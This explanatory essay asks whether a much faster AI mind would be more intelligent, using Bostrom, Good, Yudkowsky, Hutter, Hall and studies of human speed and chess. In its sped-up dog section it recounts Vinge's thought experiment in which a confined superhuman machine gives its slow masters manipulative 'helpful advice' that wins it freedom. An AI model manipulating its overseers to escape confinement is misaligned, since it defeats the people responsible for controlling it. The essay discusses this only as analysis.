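# Speed and productivity of thinking: would a much faster AI be much more intelligent?

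## What do speed, quantity and quality of thinking mean?

Computers can run a program faster, run many copies of it at once, or run a better program. If a program could think as well as a person, each of these would get more thinking done. Since the 1960s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued about how much the extra thinking would achieve. Some expect that a machine thinking thousands of times faster than a person would get through centuries of science in a few weeks, and would spend part of that time designing still better machines. Others expect much less, because on most problems the easy gains come first and each further gain takes far more thinking than the last.

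Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some comes from confusing how much a thinker produces per hour, how much it produces per unit of thought, and what it can think at all. A mathematician who works twice as fast at the same standard proves twice as many theorems per hour, but no more per unit of thought. One who stops wasting time on hopeless approaches proves more theorems with the same amount of thought, which is a gain in the *productivity of thinking*. After either change, the mathematician may still be unable to grasp the ideas that some proofs require.

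### Faster, more, better

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Chapter 3 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes different ways an intellect could far exceed the human one.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain close enough to the original to think as its owner would. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints the passage, in which an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years of unbroken thought). The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. A teacup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a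 table, which would feel like more than an hour at 10,000 times human speed. All these examples increase *serial speed*, the number of thinking steps, each depending on the one before, that a mind completes per unit of calendar time.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists now across many general fields. Firms and scientific disciplines are weak versions of it. It works by *parallel thinking*, in which many minds, or many copies of one mind, think at the same time. Chen (2023), in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's view that it suits problems that can be split into parts, solved in parallel and checked separately.

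A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, compares this to the gap between people and other animals, where the superior mind can do tasks that the lesser one in practice cannot do at all. *Quality of thinking* therefore refers to which problems a mind can solve, regardless of how fast it runs. The guide also compares speed, quantity and quality to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

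A thousand people working for a year do the same total amount of thinking as one person working a thousand times faster for a year, but the two are not equivalent when some steps depend on others. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that nobody could have designed the jet plane while somebody else was still inventing the internal combustion engine, or invented the transistor before hearing about electricity. The length of the longest such chain of steps is a problem's *serial depth*. Adding people cannot shorten the chain, but a faster thinker gets through every step sooner.

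The reading-group guide argues that speed matters at least as much as the number of minds. A mind running ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only somewhat sooner than one would. The group also has to split up the task and spend effort on communication. A group has the advantage of variety, because ten people know different things and try different approaches, but the guide argues that one fast system could try varied approaches one after another. That works only if the fast system can vary its approach, and a thousand years of one person's thinking might be quite repetitive.

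Brains do far more in parallel than ordinary computer processors, but far fewer steps in a row. A neuron fires at most around a hundred times a second, so a task that takes a person about a second, such as recognising a face, can involve only about a hundred steps in a row, although billions of neurons may work on each step. Neuroscientists call this the hundred-step rule. Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary processor in 2013 could run about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) events one after another in a day. Each event is very simple, though, and it takes a great many of them to make up a thought.

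### How speed entered the debate

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway increase in intelligence caused by AI improving AI. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. His argument made these questions important, but it had little to do with speed.

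Good's argument is about quality, because each machine is a better designer than the one before. He expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but he wrote in the same paper that the machine would probably still need to be "ultraparallel" (extracted on organism.earth's page of Good quotations).

Twenty years later, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, put numbers on a related idea. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that the pace of this improvement is proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time drops to two years. Cheaper computing then pays for more artificial scientists, who speed up the improvement further even if they think no faster than before. If spending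 stays at ten million dollars a year, Solomonoff's equations reach infinity about eleven years after the cost of ten thousand human-equivalent machines falls to 100 million dollars. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and predicted only that growth would be at least a hundredfold.

Yudkowsky's version, in the web essay "Staring into the Singularity" (1996), is about speed alone. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes the steps. Computing speed doubles every two years. Put more exactly, it doubles every two years *of work*. More exactly still, it doubles every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the researchers themselves experience them. Now let AIs equal to human researchers take over the research. After two years their speed doubles. They can then fit two subjective years into one calendar year, so the next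 doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, then six weeks. The intervals shrink by half each time, and their sum is finite:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

After *n* doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times faster, and the infinitely many doublings that remain all happen in the next day and a half or so. Mathematicians call growth that becomes infinite in finite time a *singularity*. Futurists borrowed the word for the break in history that they expect an intelligence explosion to cause.

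Human engineers took about two years over each doubling. Yudkowsky's series depends on every later doubling also taking two "subjective" years, meaning two years of thinking, no matter how many came before it. Progress per calendar year is then proportional to thinking speed. If each doubling instead takes twice as much thinking as the last, the machines' extra speed exactly cancels the extra difficulty, so every interval is two calendar years and there is no explosion.

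The economist Robin Hanson (1996), answering Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list, objected that computer power is not the same as smartness and that the claim about subjective years needed an argument. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) asked whose thinking the pace of hardware progress is supposed to depend on. If it depends on all of humanity's thinking, computers should have improved during the long ages in which the population grew, but they did not improve at all. If it depends on the thinking that goes into hardware research, the pace should have risen with the number of researchers. Hanson doubted that it had, but asked whether anyone had figures. Hanson also did not expect that doubling the research staff next year would double the pace.

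These are fair points, but they are mostly about headcount. One can accept that doubling the number of engineers would not halve the time to the next chip and still think that doubling their speed would. Yudkowsky (2013) makes a similar point about Intel, which could have hired twice as many researchers but did not try to bring out new generations twice as fast, presumably because its most valuable discoveries had to wait for earlier ones. Damien Sullivan (1998), in the same exchange with Hanson, raised a difficulty that bears more directly on speed. Chip designers used software running on each generation of chips to help lay out and simulate the next. If these tools kept getting faster and a doubling still took about two years, then doublings were probably getting harder.

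Yudkowsky partly conceded within hours. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the series illustrated positive feedback and was not a technical argument. He said it was not even plausible as a scenario, partly because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, but mainly because it left out increases in intelligence "rather than mere speed". By 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to be a main driver of an intelligence explosion, and pointed instead to better algorithms and to AIs spreading onto more of the existing hardware.

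People still discuss the series, though its author has lost confidence in it, because it isolates speed so cleanly. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a runaway increase in how fast minds run a *speed explosion*. He treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, so either could happen without the other, or both could happen together. If each machine needs two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and this continues indefinitely, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years. After ten generations, the machines would be about 1,000 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent (assuming a scale on which "10% more intelligent" makes sense). Chalmers expects physics to stop any such process short of infinity, though perhaps far above the human level.

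This distinction is still easy to overlook. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observes that some recent economic models of AI improving AI track only how efficiently the AI uses its computing power. Greater efficiency means more artificial labour from the same machines, so these models describe an explosion in the quantity of thinking without modelling a rise in its quality.

### Returns to thinking

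How much any of this matters depends on *returns to thinking*, that is, on how results grow as more thinking goes in. Write R₀ for the results a thinker gets now, *k* for the factor by which the thinking increases, and R for the new results. Three simple curves cover most of what people have in mind:

- Linear returns: R = R₀ × k. Twice the thinking gives twice the results.
- Square-root returns: R = R₀ × √k. Twice the thinking gives about 1.4 times the results.
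- Logarithmic returns: R = R₀ + b × log₁₀ k. Each tenfold increase in thinking adds the same fixed amount, *b*.

The linear and square-root curves are both *power-law returns*, R = R₀ × kᵖ, in which each tenfold increase in thinking multiplies the results by the same factor. The power *p* is 1 for the linear curve and ½ for the square root. Economists who model research apply such a power, λ (lambda), to the number of researchers. They usually assume it is at most 1, and below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work or lose time to coordination.

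Take a laboratory that produces 100 useful results a year, and suppose that under logarithmic returns each tenfold increase in thinking adds 10 more. Its yearly output would then be:

| Returns | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Square root | 316 | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| Logarithmic (b = 10) | 110 | 130 | 160 |

With 1,000 times as much thinking, the laboratory is 1,000 times as productive under linear returns, about 32 times as productive under square-root returns, and 1.3 times as productive under the logarithmic returns assumed here. To double its output, it needs two times, four times and ten billion times as much thinking, respectively.

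The logarithmic row depends heavily on the size of the step, which I-chose-it-myself numbers like 10 can disguise.

If b is 100 instead of 10, the same thousandfold increase raises the laboratory's output from 100 results to 400. But that value of b also implies that a laboratory doing a tenth as much thinking would produce no results.

The pattern of returns also depends on the measure. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the strength of chess programs from the 1980s on. Strength rises in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power behind the programs grew exponentially, so the returns look logarithmic. But the plot measures strength in Elo rating points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor of about 1.8. If the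 rating grows with the logarithm of computing power, the odds of winning therefore follow a power law.

Returns could also be better than linear. Solomonoff thought that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would do much more than *n* times the science, because its parts could share everything they know in full detail, whereas two scientists can only talk to each other. A thousandfold increase also may not be worth the same if it comes from one mind running faster as it would be if it came from a thousand minds working in parallel.

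### The sceptical argument

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes several positions in the debate, including a pessimistic one called the "intelligence fizzle". On this view, steady gains in performance on most interesting tasks need exponentially growing amounts of computing, so an AI working to improve itself would get returns that grow only with the logarithm of its effort. If so, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

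Applied to speed, the argument is as follows: (1) More thinking brings only logarithmic gains. (2) Humanity as a whole does billions of times as much thinking as one person but is only modestly smarter. (3) A much faster AI differs from a person only in doing more thinking in the same time. (4) Therefore, a much faster AI would be only modestly smarter than a person.

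## Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

The third step of the sceptical argument treats a much faster AI as a person who gets more thinking done in the same time. On that view, speed increases how much a mind thinks but not how well. Its defenders usually give the example of a sped-up dog.

### The sped-up dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expects the answer to be no, so he distinguishes *weak superhumanity*, a human-equivalent mind sped up, from *strong superhumanity*, which he finds hard to describe but thinks would be profoundly different. These correspond fairly closely to Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence.

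Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. His dog example comes from a passage about whether people could safely confine a superhuman machine. He asks the reader to imagine being held prisoner by masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that the prisoner would, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. For the masters, three of those years would last about a minute and a half.

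He added in brackets that a dog mind might be a different matter if someone "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up. The rewiring would supply the ability, and the speed would then give the dog more chances to use it. Unfortunately, the slightly changed version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), omits this aside.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argues against expecting runaway growth in machine intelligence. Believers in a singularity often point out that silicon is much faster than brain tissue, and that Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) keeps widening the gap. Walsh replies that "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess". He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of writing, but doubted that runaway growth would follow.

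Walsh adds that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not shorten. This argument is less convincing, because a mind running 100 times faster than a person could get through twenty years of reading in about ten weeks. It would not have this advantage when learning from conversations with people, who would still talk at their usual pace.

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared Walsh's six arguments with his own arguments, published in 2015, and found them almost identical. But they differ on speed. Walsh denies that speed alone makes a mind more intelligent, while Yampolskiy accepts that it does but denies that this amounts to self-improvement. Yampolskiy had written that a faster processor or more memory improves the performance of almost any system, but does not make the system better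 at improving itself, which takes new algorithms. By performance he meant intelligence, and he points out that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would get a higher score.

Timed tests measure speed and quality of thinking together. Suppose a test has 60 questions in order of difficulty, and a candidate who could solve the first 45 with unlimited time reaches only question 30 before time runs out. Enough extra speed would raise the score to 45, but no higher.

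Yampolskiy then disputes the dog argument. He notes that nobody has had thousands of years to try teaching a dog chess. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and teachers using new methods and more time have taught complex skills to people considered unteachable. In response to the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures, he cites reports of people with nearly normal abilities despite missing most of their brain, which suggest to him that brain tissue is more general than it looks. He regards the dog argument as speculation until someone tests it on an accurately simulated dog.

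Yampolskiy is right that nobody has done the experiment, but his examples don't make it look promising. The people with missing brain tissue still had human brains, and the successful pupils had new teaching methods as well as more time. His comparison with Intel's 286 processor from the 1980s arguably helps Walsh. Yampolskiy writes that the chip was too slow to recognise live speech but would manage it if it ran fast enough. That would also require somebody to write a speech-recognition program for it. More speed can make an existing program finish in time, but as far as anyone knows, the dog has no chess program to speed up.

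Comparisons between species also suggest that intelligence is more than speed. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms and "not just faster".

### Faster than what?

Hutter also shows that the effect of speed depends on what else speeds up. He considers an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, and its environment. For example, if the agent is a doctor, the environment is the laboratory and the patients.

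If the doctor, the laboratory and the patients all run ten times faster, the doctor orders the same tests and makes the same decisions in a tenth of the time. Without an outside clock, nobody involved could tell that anything had changed. Hutter applies this to a virtual world of simulated people. If faster computers speed up everything in it equally, the inhabitants notice nothing unless they can see the real world, where everybody would now appear slower but, Hutter remarks, not dumber. If the speed-up grew to infinity, an endless future for the inhabitants would fit into a finite stretch of outside time, and none of them need ever become cleverer. People outside could record events and replay them in slow motion for a while, but they would fall further and further behind and eventually might see only noise. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion,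 and that even if intelligence did explode, perhaps nobody inside or outside would experience it.

If instead only the laboratory and the patients speed up, the effect for the doctor is the same as being slowed down. Test results seem to come back almost at once, so the doctor can base each decision on more information, though with less thought. Hutter compares this to having slow colleagues who suddenly speed up, which would make anyone more productive. The improvement has a limit, because a mind with fixed computing power can take in, or even search through, only so much information.

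In the final case, only the doctor speeds up. To the doctor, test results seem to take ten times as long to arrive, which leaves ten times as long to think about each one. The doctor becomes better at reflecting on the evidence but has less new evidence per hour of thought. Hutter expects better decisions here too, and calls such reflection a key aspect of intelligence. He suspects there is again a limit, since a given amount of information can support only so many conclusions, but he finds this much less clear.

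Like the fast doctor, a fast AI simply makes better decisions from the point of view of anyone working at normal speed. A chess opponent who does thirty minutes' worth of thinking in a three-minute turn looks like a stronger player. You could not tell from the moves alone whether the opponent was faster or better.

This is why Hutter finds no clear line between speed and intelligence. One program can give the same answers as another, but faster, because it uses a cleverer method. If faster hardware does not make a machine more intelligent, then by the same reasoning the cleverer method does not make the program more intelligent, which seems odd.

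Many AI programs are also *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any moment and give an answer, and which generally give better answers the longer they run. For such a program, extra speed does improve decisions. On simple, well-defined problems, such as some kinds of search and planning, it may eventually find the best possible answer. On realistic problems that involve learning, programs often level off below the best answer, and extra speed then does nothing. (AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, makes the best possible decision in any situation but needs infinite computing power.)

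Speed and quality of thinking are easier to tell apart when there is no deadline. Quality, as defined earlier, concerns which problems a mind can solve however long it takes. With a deadline, a fast mind can solve problems that a slow one cannot, even if the slow one would eventually solve them too. In these terms, Vinge's dog is a program whose performance no longer improves with more time.

### The same discoveries, sooner

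Human science as a whole does not seem to have levelled off, and J. Storrs Hall uses it as his model of what a self-improving AI would be like. *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* lists Hall among the critics of a rapid takeoff. His essay "AIs: smarter or just faster?" appeared as the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*.

Hall, writing well before current systems, observes that every learning AI system built by then had eventually stopped improving. He suggests biological evolution and the scientific community as examples of learners that have kept going. Neither relies on individuals who improve themselves. An animal cannot improve its own genes, and a scientist's IQ stays about the same for life. Hall suspects that the average scientist may even be a little less clever than in Galileo's day, because there are so many more of them. But the stock of knowledge grows,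 and one scientist's discovery can lead to better instruments, communication or modelling tools that make many others more effective. Hall thinks that people who expect runaway self-improvement confuse this kind of growth with a rising IQ.

Hall does allow for a minimum level of complexity. John von Neumann thought that machines which build other machines face a "complexity barrier". A machine below a certain complexity builds only machines simpler than itself, while one above it can build more complex machines, which can build still more complex ones, without limit. Hall argues that if von Neumann was right, a self-improving AI will be much like the scientific community, but faster. A graph of knowledge and capability over time would show "exactly the same line" as for a purely human future, with different dates along the bottom. In the simplest version, if AIs take over research and work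 *k* times as fast as people, a discovery that people would have made after *t* years comes after *t*/*k* years. At 100 times human speed, a discovery due in two centuries arrives in two years.

Hall accepts that things might happen very fast, but doubts that speed would produce a different quality of mind. He imagines a robot with 100,000 first-rate minds in its head, each running at 100 times human speed, and is happy to call it a "hyperhuman intellect". He doesn't think, though, that it could understand anything that those minds could not have understood given enough centuries.

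The line also stays unchanged only if all of science speeds up together, including the experiments. If only the scientists speed up, they have more time to think about each result, as Hutter's fast agent does. Theory would then get further ahead of experiment than it does now, and some discoveries would come in a different order.

Hall challenges anyone who disagrees to describe a form of intelligence that a computer could run, that began as a program written by people, and that no arrangement of people could simulate, however fast they worked. He believes there is none, because scientists could together imitate a Turing machine. This is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules and can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can.

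Yudkowsky has an answer to this, although he was responding to a similar idea in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002). In the novel, a "General Intelligence Theorem" guarantees that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there are human-level minds on fast computers but no superintelligences. Yudkowsky points out that some people probably cannot understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. If such a person were immortal, never got bored and had an endless paper tape, they could simulate by hand a giant Turing machine that in turn simulates von Neumann. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person writing the symbols still would not, because nothing in their own brain would represent the ideas in a usable form.

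Yudkowsky notes that this resembles a standard reply to the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The reply is that any understanding belongs to the whole system, not to the man.

This seems to me-and-you obvious once stated, yet it breaks Hall's argument at an important point.

Even if people could simulate a greater mind, they might not understand what it understands. The test is also too easy to pass. Yudkowsky remarks that an immortal mouse would also pass it, but nobody concludes that mice are as intelligent as people.

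The tape would still produce von Neumann's theorems, and Hall could reply that results matter more than understanding. But the theorems would be the work of a better mind running on very slow hardware. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons), each active about once a second. A person simulating one of these events per second would need about three million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought. Hall's 100,000 fast minds, dividing the work perfectly, would need nearly four months. They would do better to run the program on a computer, and they would then have built a mind both better and faster than their own.

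None of this proves that there are ideas beyond the best human minds. Yudkowsky admits that every future technology people can now imagine seems to be within reach of human abstraction. He does not consider this strong evidence, and it can't be, since nobody can list technologies whose principles they can't grasp. Hall may be right about human understanding, but the possibility of simulation gives no reason to think so.

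### Steps that have to wait

By Hall's argument, a fast AI would make its discoveries far sooner, even if it understood nothing that people could not. Adding more scientists would not have the same effect, because it would not reduce the number of steps that must be done one after another.

Yudkowsky describes time as an economic resource that allows events to happen one after another. He thinks this is most of what separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first. Modern technology, which would look like magic to someone from the eleventh century, depends on long chains of inventions.

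Adding people to a project cannot make it shorter than its longest chain of dependent steps, but speeding up their thinking can. Suppose a project needs *W* days of thinking in total, and its longest chain takes *D* days. A team of *n* people, each working at *s* times normal speed, needs at least *D*/*s* days or *W*/(*n* × *s*) days, whichever is longer. If *W* is 10,000 and *D* is 500, one person at normal speed takes 10,000 days. Twenty people take at least 500 days, and so do a thousand people. One person working a thousand times faster takes ten days, and twenty such people could in principle finish in half a day.

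The same asymmetry holds for computers. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but several slow processors cannot always do the work of a fast one. Yudkowsky therefore expects greater speed to be more useful than greater numbers.

Under the hundred-step rule, the brain's chains of sequential steps are short, while a computer's can be enormously long. Yudkowsky calculates that if people had been talking for the past 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about 10¹² remarks long. At the speed he gives for an ordinary 2013 processor, a computer gets through that many sequential steps in about a quarter of an hour.

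The speed of a chip is a poor guide to the speed of a mind running on it, because a computer imitating a brain may have to do in sequence much of what billions of neurons do at once. The brain also accomplishes a lot in few sequential steps. Yudkowsky points out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov could compete with IBM's Deep Blue while examining about two moves a second, compared with many millions for the computer.

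Serial depth limits evolution too. If gene variant B is useful only to animals that have variant A, it cannot spread much until A is common, and a variant that depends on both cannot spread much until both are common. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why human brains look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even though our ancestors probably experienced intense selection for intelligence. Evolution had only a few hundred thousand generations to change the design. Modest changes in size and wiring, without faster neurons, were apparently enough to take our ancestors from something like a chimpanzee's abilities to ours. This fits Vinge's remark about rewiring the dog.

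It also helps to explain why Yudkowsky thinks that sped-up humans "would not constitute superintelligences". Bostrom would call them speed superintelligences, so part of this disagreement is about the word "superintelligence". The rest is about which improvements are most valuable. Yudkowsky ranks having more minds lowest, having larger or faster minds higher, and having better-designed minds highest, though he admits that the ranking is informal.

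Yudkowsky finds some evidence in chess. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 Elo and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 with 2.4 billion. The comparison is rough because the two ratings do not come from the same set of opponents, but a 500-point lead corresponds to odds of winning of about 18 to 1. The later program therefore played much better with about a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky thinks this is typical. In most areas where computers are improving, he would rather have today's algorithms on a ten-year-old machine than the reverse.

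A better algorithm can make a mind faster by reducing the number of steps a thought requires. Yudkowsky guesses that the essential thoughts that changed his views between 1997 and 2013 would take about twenty days if put end to end. Cutting out everything else would have had the same effect as thinking nearly 300 times faster. That would be a gain in the productivity of thinking, though an outside observer might well call it speed.

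He also takes speed itself seriously. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light, and he argues that physics should allow thought to run at least a million times faster than it does in the brain. At that rate, 20.9 hours would give a mind as much thinking time as the years between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. He suggests imagining a whole civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection. That civilisation could accomplish much more than one quick-witted prisoner.

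### What the dog leaves open

The dog argument works for a mind that lacks an ability altogether. Let *p* be the chance that a mind solves a certain problem in one attempt. If its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is zero, this chance is zero for any *n*, so a dog with no chance of solving the problem in one attempt would still fail after a thousand years of trying. When *p* is one in a thousand, the mind has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, and it almost always succeeds at least once in ten thousand.

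After watching a few failures, nobody could tell a mind with a tiny chance of success from one with no chance. Yampolskiy in effect suggests that the dog's chances at chess are tiny but not zero. That seems unlikely for a dog, but it is often true of a researcher facing a hard problem, who may fail for years and then succeed.

Real attempts are not independent. A mind may keep having the same ideas, or fail to recognise a good one. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. He also expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, although at a million times human speed three weeks would be more than 57,000 years for that mind.

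In *What about the Singularity?*, the AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers describes a case that the dog example does not cover. His laboratory builds a human-level AI around noon one Friday, and everyone leaves to celebrate without shutting down the computers. Kuipers estimates that electronics are six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain, though he notes that the brain does far more in parallel. If the AI thought a million times faster than a person, it would have had the equivalent of almost 7,900 years to think on its own by nine o'clock on Monday morning.

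This AI can already do whatever a human researcher can, so the extra time is useful even without new abilities. How useful depends on the returns to thinking. If they are linear, the AI produces almost 7,900 times as much in the weekend as one person does in a year. If they are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in thinking adds the same fixed amount, so the AI produces one year's results plus almost four of those increments.

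## What do people gain from thinking faster or for longer?

People differ in how quickly they think, and chess tournaments give the same players more or less time. Psychologists have used both to measure how much people gain from extra speed and extra time. These differences are far smaller than the millionfold speedup that Kuipers imagines for an AI, which nobody can test on a human researcher.

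### Quick people and test scores

Tests of mental speed use tasks so easy that almost nobody would get them wrong given enough time, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. People who are quick at these tasks also tend to do well on intelligence tests. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies of this link, spanning fifty years and 53,542 people.

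*Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) describes the correlations in that review as strong, but its own are fairly modest. Among 1,176 young adults, general intelligence had a correlation of 0.25 with one speed test and 0.43 with another (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The second test, which involved sorting cards, also measures mental flexibility, so 0.25 is probably closer to the effect of speed alone. A correlation of 0.25 means that people who are one standard deviation faster than average score about 4 IQ points above average, while 0.43 means they score about 6 points above.

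Fast thinking may help people solve test problems, but a brain that works well in general might also produce both speed and intelligence. Reaction time predicts death better than high blood pressure or obesity does. Quick reactions presumably don't themselves lengthen people's lives, so reaction time must partly reflect something else, such as general health. Schirner and colleagues also mention an important argument against speed as the cause of intelligence, which is that people who train their mental speed do not improve on tasks they haven't practised.

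### Faster on nicotine

A better way to find out is to speed people up and test them again. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this in *Faster, but not smarter*, using nicotine given through the skin. Each of the 47 participants took the tests once on nicotine and once on a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which.

Schubert and colleagues measured speed with the Sternberg task, in which people memorise a short list and then say whether an item was on it. People responded faster on nicotine. A brain wave called the P3, which appears roughly a third of a second or more after a person sees something significant, also came earlier. But nicotine had no statistically significant effect on intelligence test scores, and the researchers concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggest instead that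 some structural properties of the brain affect both speed and intelligence.

That conclusion is a bit strong for the evidence. According to the abstract of their conference talk, *Faster equals smarter?*, the treatment explained an estimated 8% of the variation in reaction times, 12% in the P3 and 5% in intelligence scores (measured by ω², omega squared). The last figure isn't zero, though it could easily be due to chance (p = .078).

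The expected gain was also small. If nicotine made people faster by a third of a standard deviation, and the whole correlation between speed and intelligence came from speed causing intelligence, the correlations of 0.25 and 0.43 above would imply a rise of only one or two IQ points. An experiment with 47 people could easily miss that, so it is better evidence against a large effect of speed than against a small one.

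Other nicotine studies disagree with each other. In *Smoking and Raven IQ*, people scored significantly higher on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a difficult reasoning test, in a session where they smoked than in one where they didn't. But smokers know when they are smoking, so their expectations may have affected the scores. If they smoked regularly, withdrawal may also have lowered their scores in the session without smoking. A review of nicotine research, *Insights into Pharmacological Activities of Nicotine and 6-Hydroxy-L-nicotine, a Bacterial Nicotine Derivative*, calls the findings on short-term mental effects contradictory. It describes a study of 22 occasional smokers in which smoking did not improve attention, working memory or visuospatial reasoning.

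Nicotine may also speed up people's physical responses more than their thinking. Vangkilde, Bundesen and Coull, in *Prompt but inefficient*, point out that most studies of nicotine and attention measure how fast people physically respond, so they used a test that scores only accuracy. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* reports that the 24 non-smokers in their experiment became faster but performed worse. The objection about physical responses applies less to the study by Schubert and colleagues, because the P3 does not depend on how quickly a person presses a button.

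### Slower on the hard questions

Schirner and colleagues also looked at how long people took on a reasoning test with no time limit. Its 24 pattern puzzles get steadily harder. People with higher general intelligence took longer to reach their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.50.

High scorers could have taken longer partly because the test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so they see more of the hard puzzles, which take everyone longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people on each puzzle separately. More intelligent people answered the first eight puzzles correctly sooner but took longer on the other sixteen.

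The researchers then built computer models of 650 participants' brains to explain the result. In the models, brain regions whose activity was less synchronised reached decisions too early, while more synchronised regions took longer to process the evidence and made fewer mistakes. On a puzzle with several parts, it can help to delay the main decision until the smaller ones are settled.

Lucky guesses might account for some of the difference. The comparison covers only correct answers, and puzzles of this kind are multiple-choice. Some of the low scorers who got the hardest ones right were probably guessing, which is quick.

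Unlimited time still does not make everyone equally good at the test. Schirner and colleagues note that some people cannot solve such puzzles however long they have, whereas almost anyone could get a perfect score on a speed test with enough time. This difference between speed and quality of thinking appears among ordinary people as well as between people and dogs.

Professional chess players' moves tend to be worse when they spend longer on them. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* describes a study by the economist Uwe Sunde and colleagues that found this by comparing each player's moves against the same opponent in different positions that a computer rated equally difficult. Sunde's explanation is that people think for longer when they find a position confusing. The time they choose to spend is therefore little evidence of how much they would gain from having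 more. Measuring that gain requires someone else to set the time limit.

### Chess against the clock

Chess is useful here because tournaments set strict time limits and computers can evaluate every move. In 2003, the psychologists Chabris and Hearst compared rapid and classical games between the same top grandmasters. Players averaged less than 30 seconds a move in the rapid games and about three minutes in the classical ones. Chabris and Hearst counted a move as a blunder if a strong chess program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one. They found 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in rapid games and 5.02 in classical games.

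They called this a substantial difference. Gobet disagreed in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, because players with less than a sixth of the usual time made only 36.5% more blunders. If good chess depended mainly on calculating ahead, he argued, blunders should have increased more. He thinks experts mostly recognise familiar patterns, which takes very little time. He also cites the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's judgement that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long.

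*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) found that results in blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game (less than 5% of the normal time), accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. This shows only that the best players at slow chess are usually also the best at fast chess. It supports Gobet less than it seems to, because the figure would be the same if everyone became equally worse when rushed.

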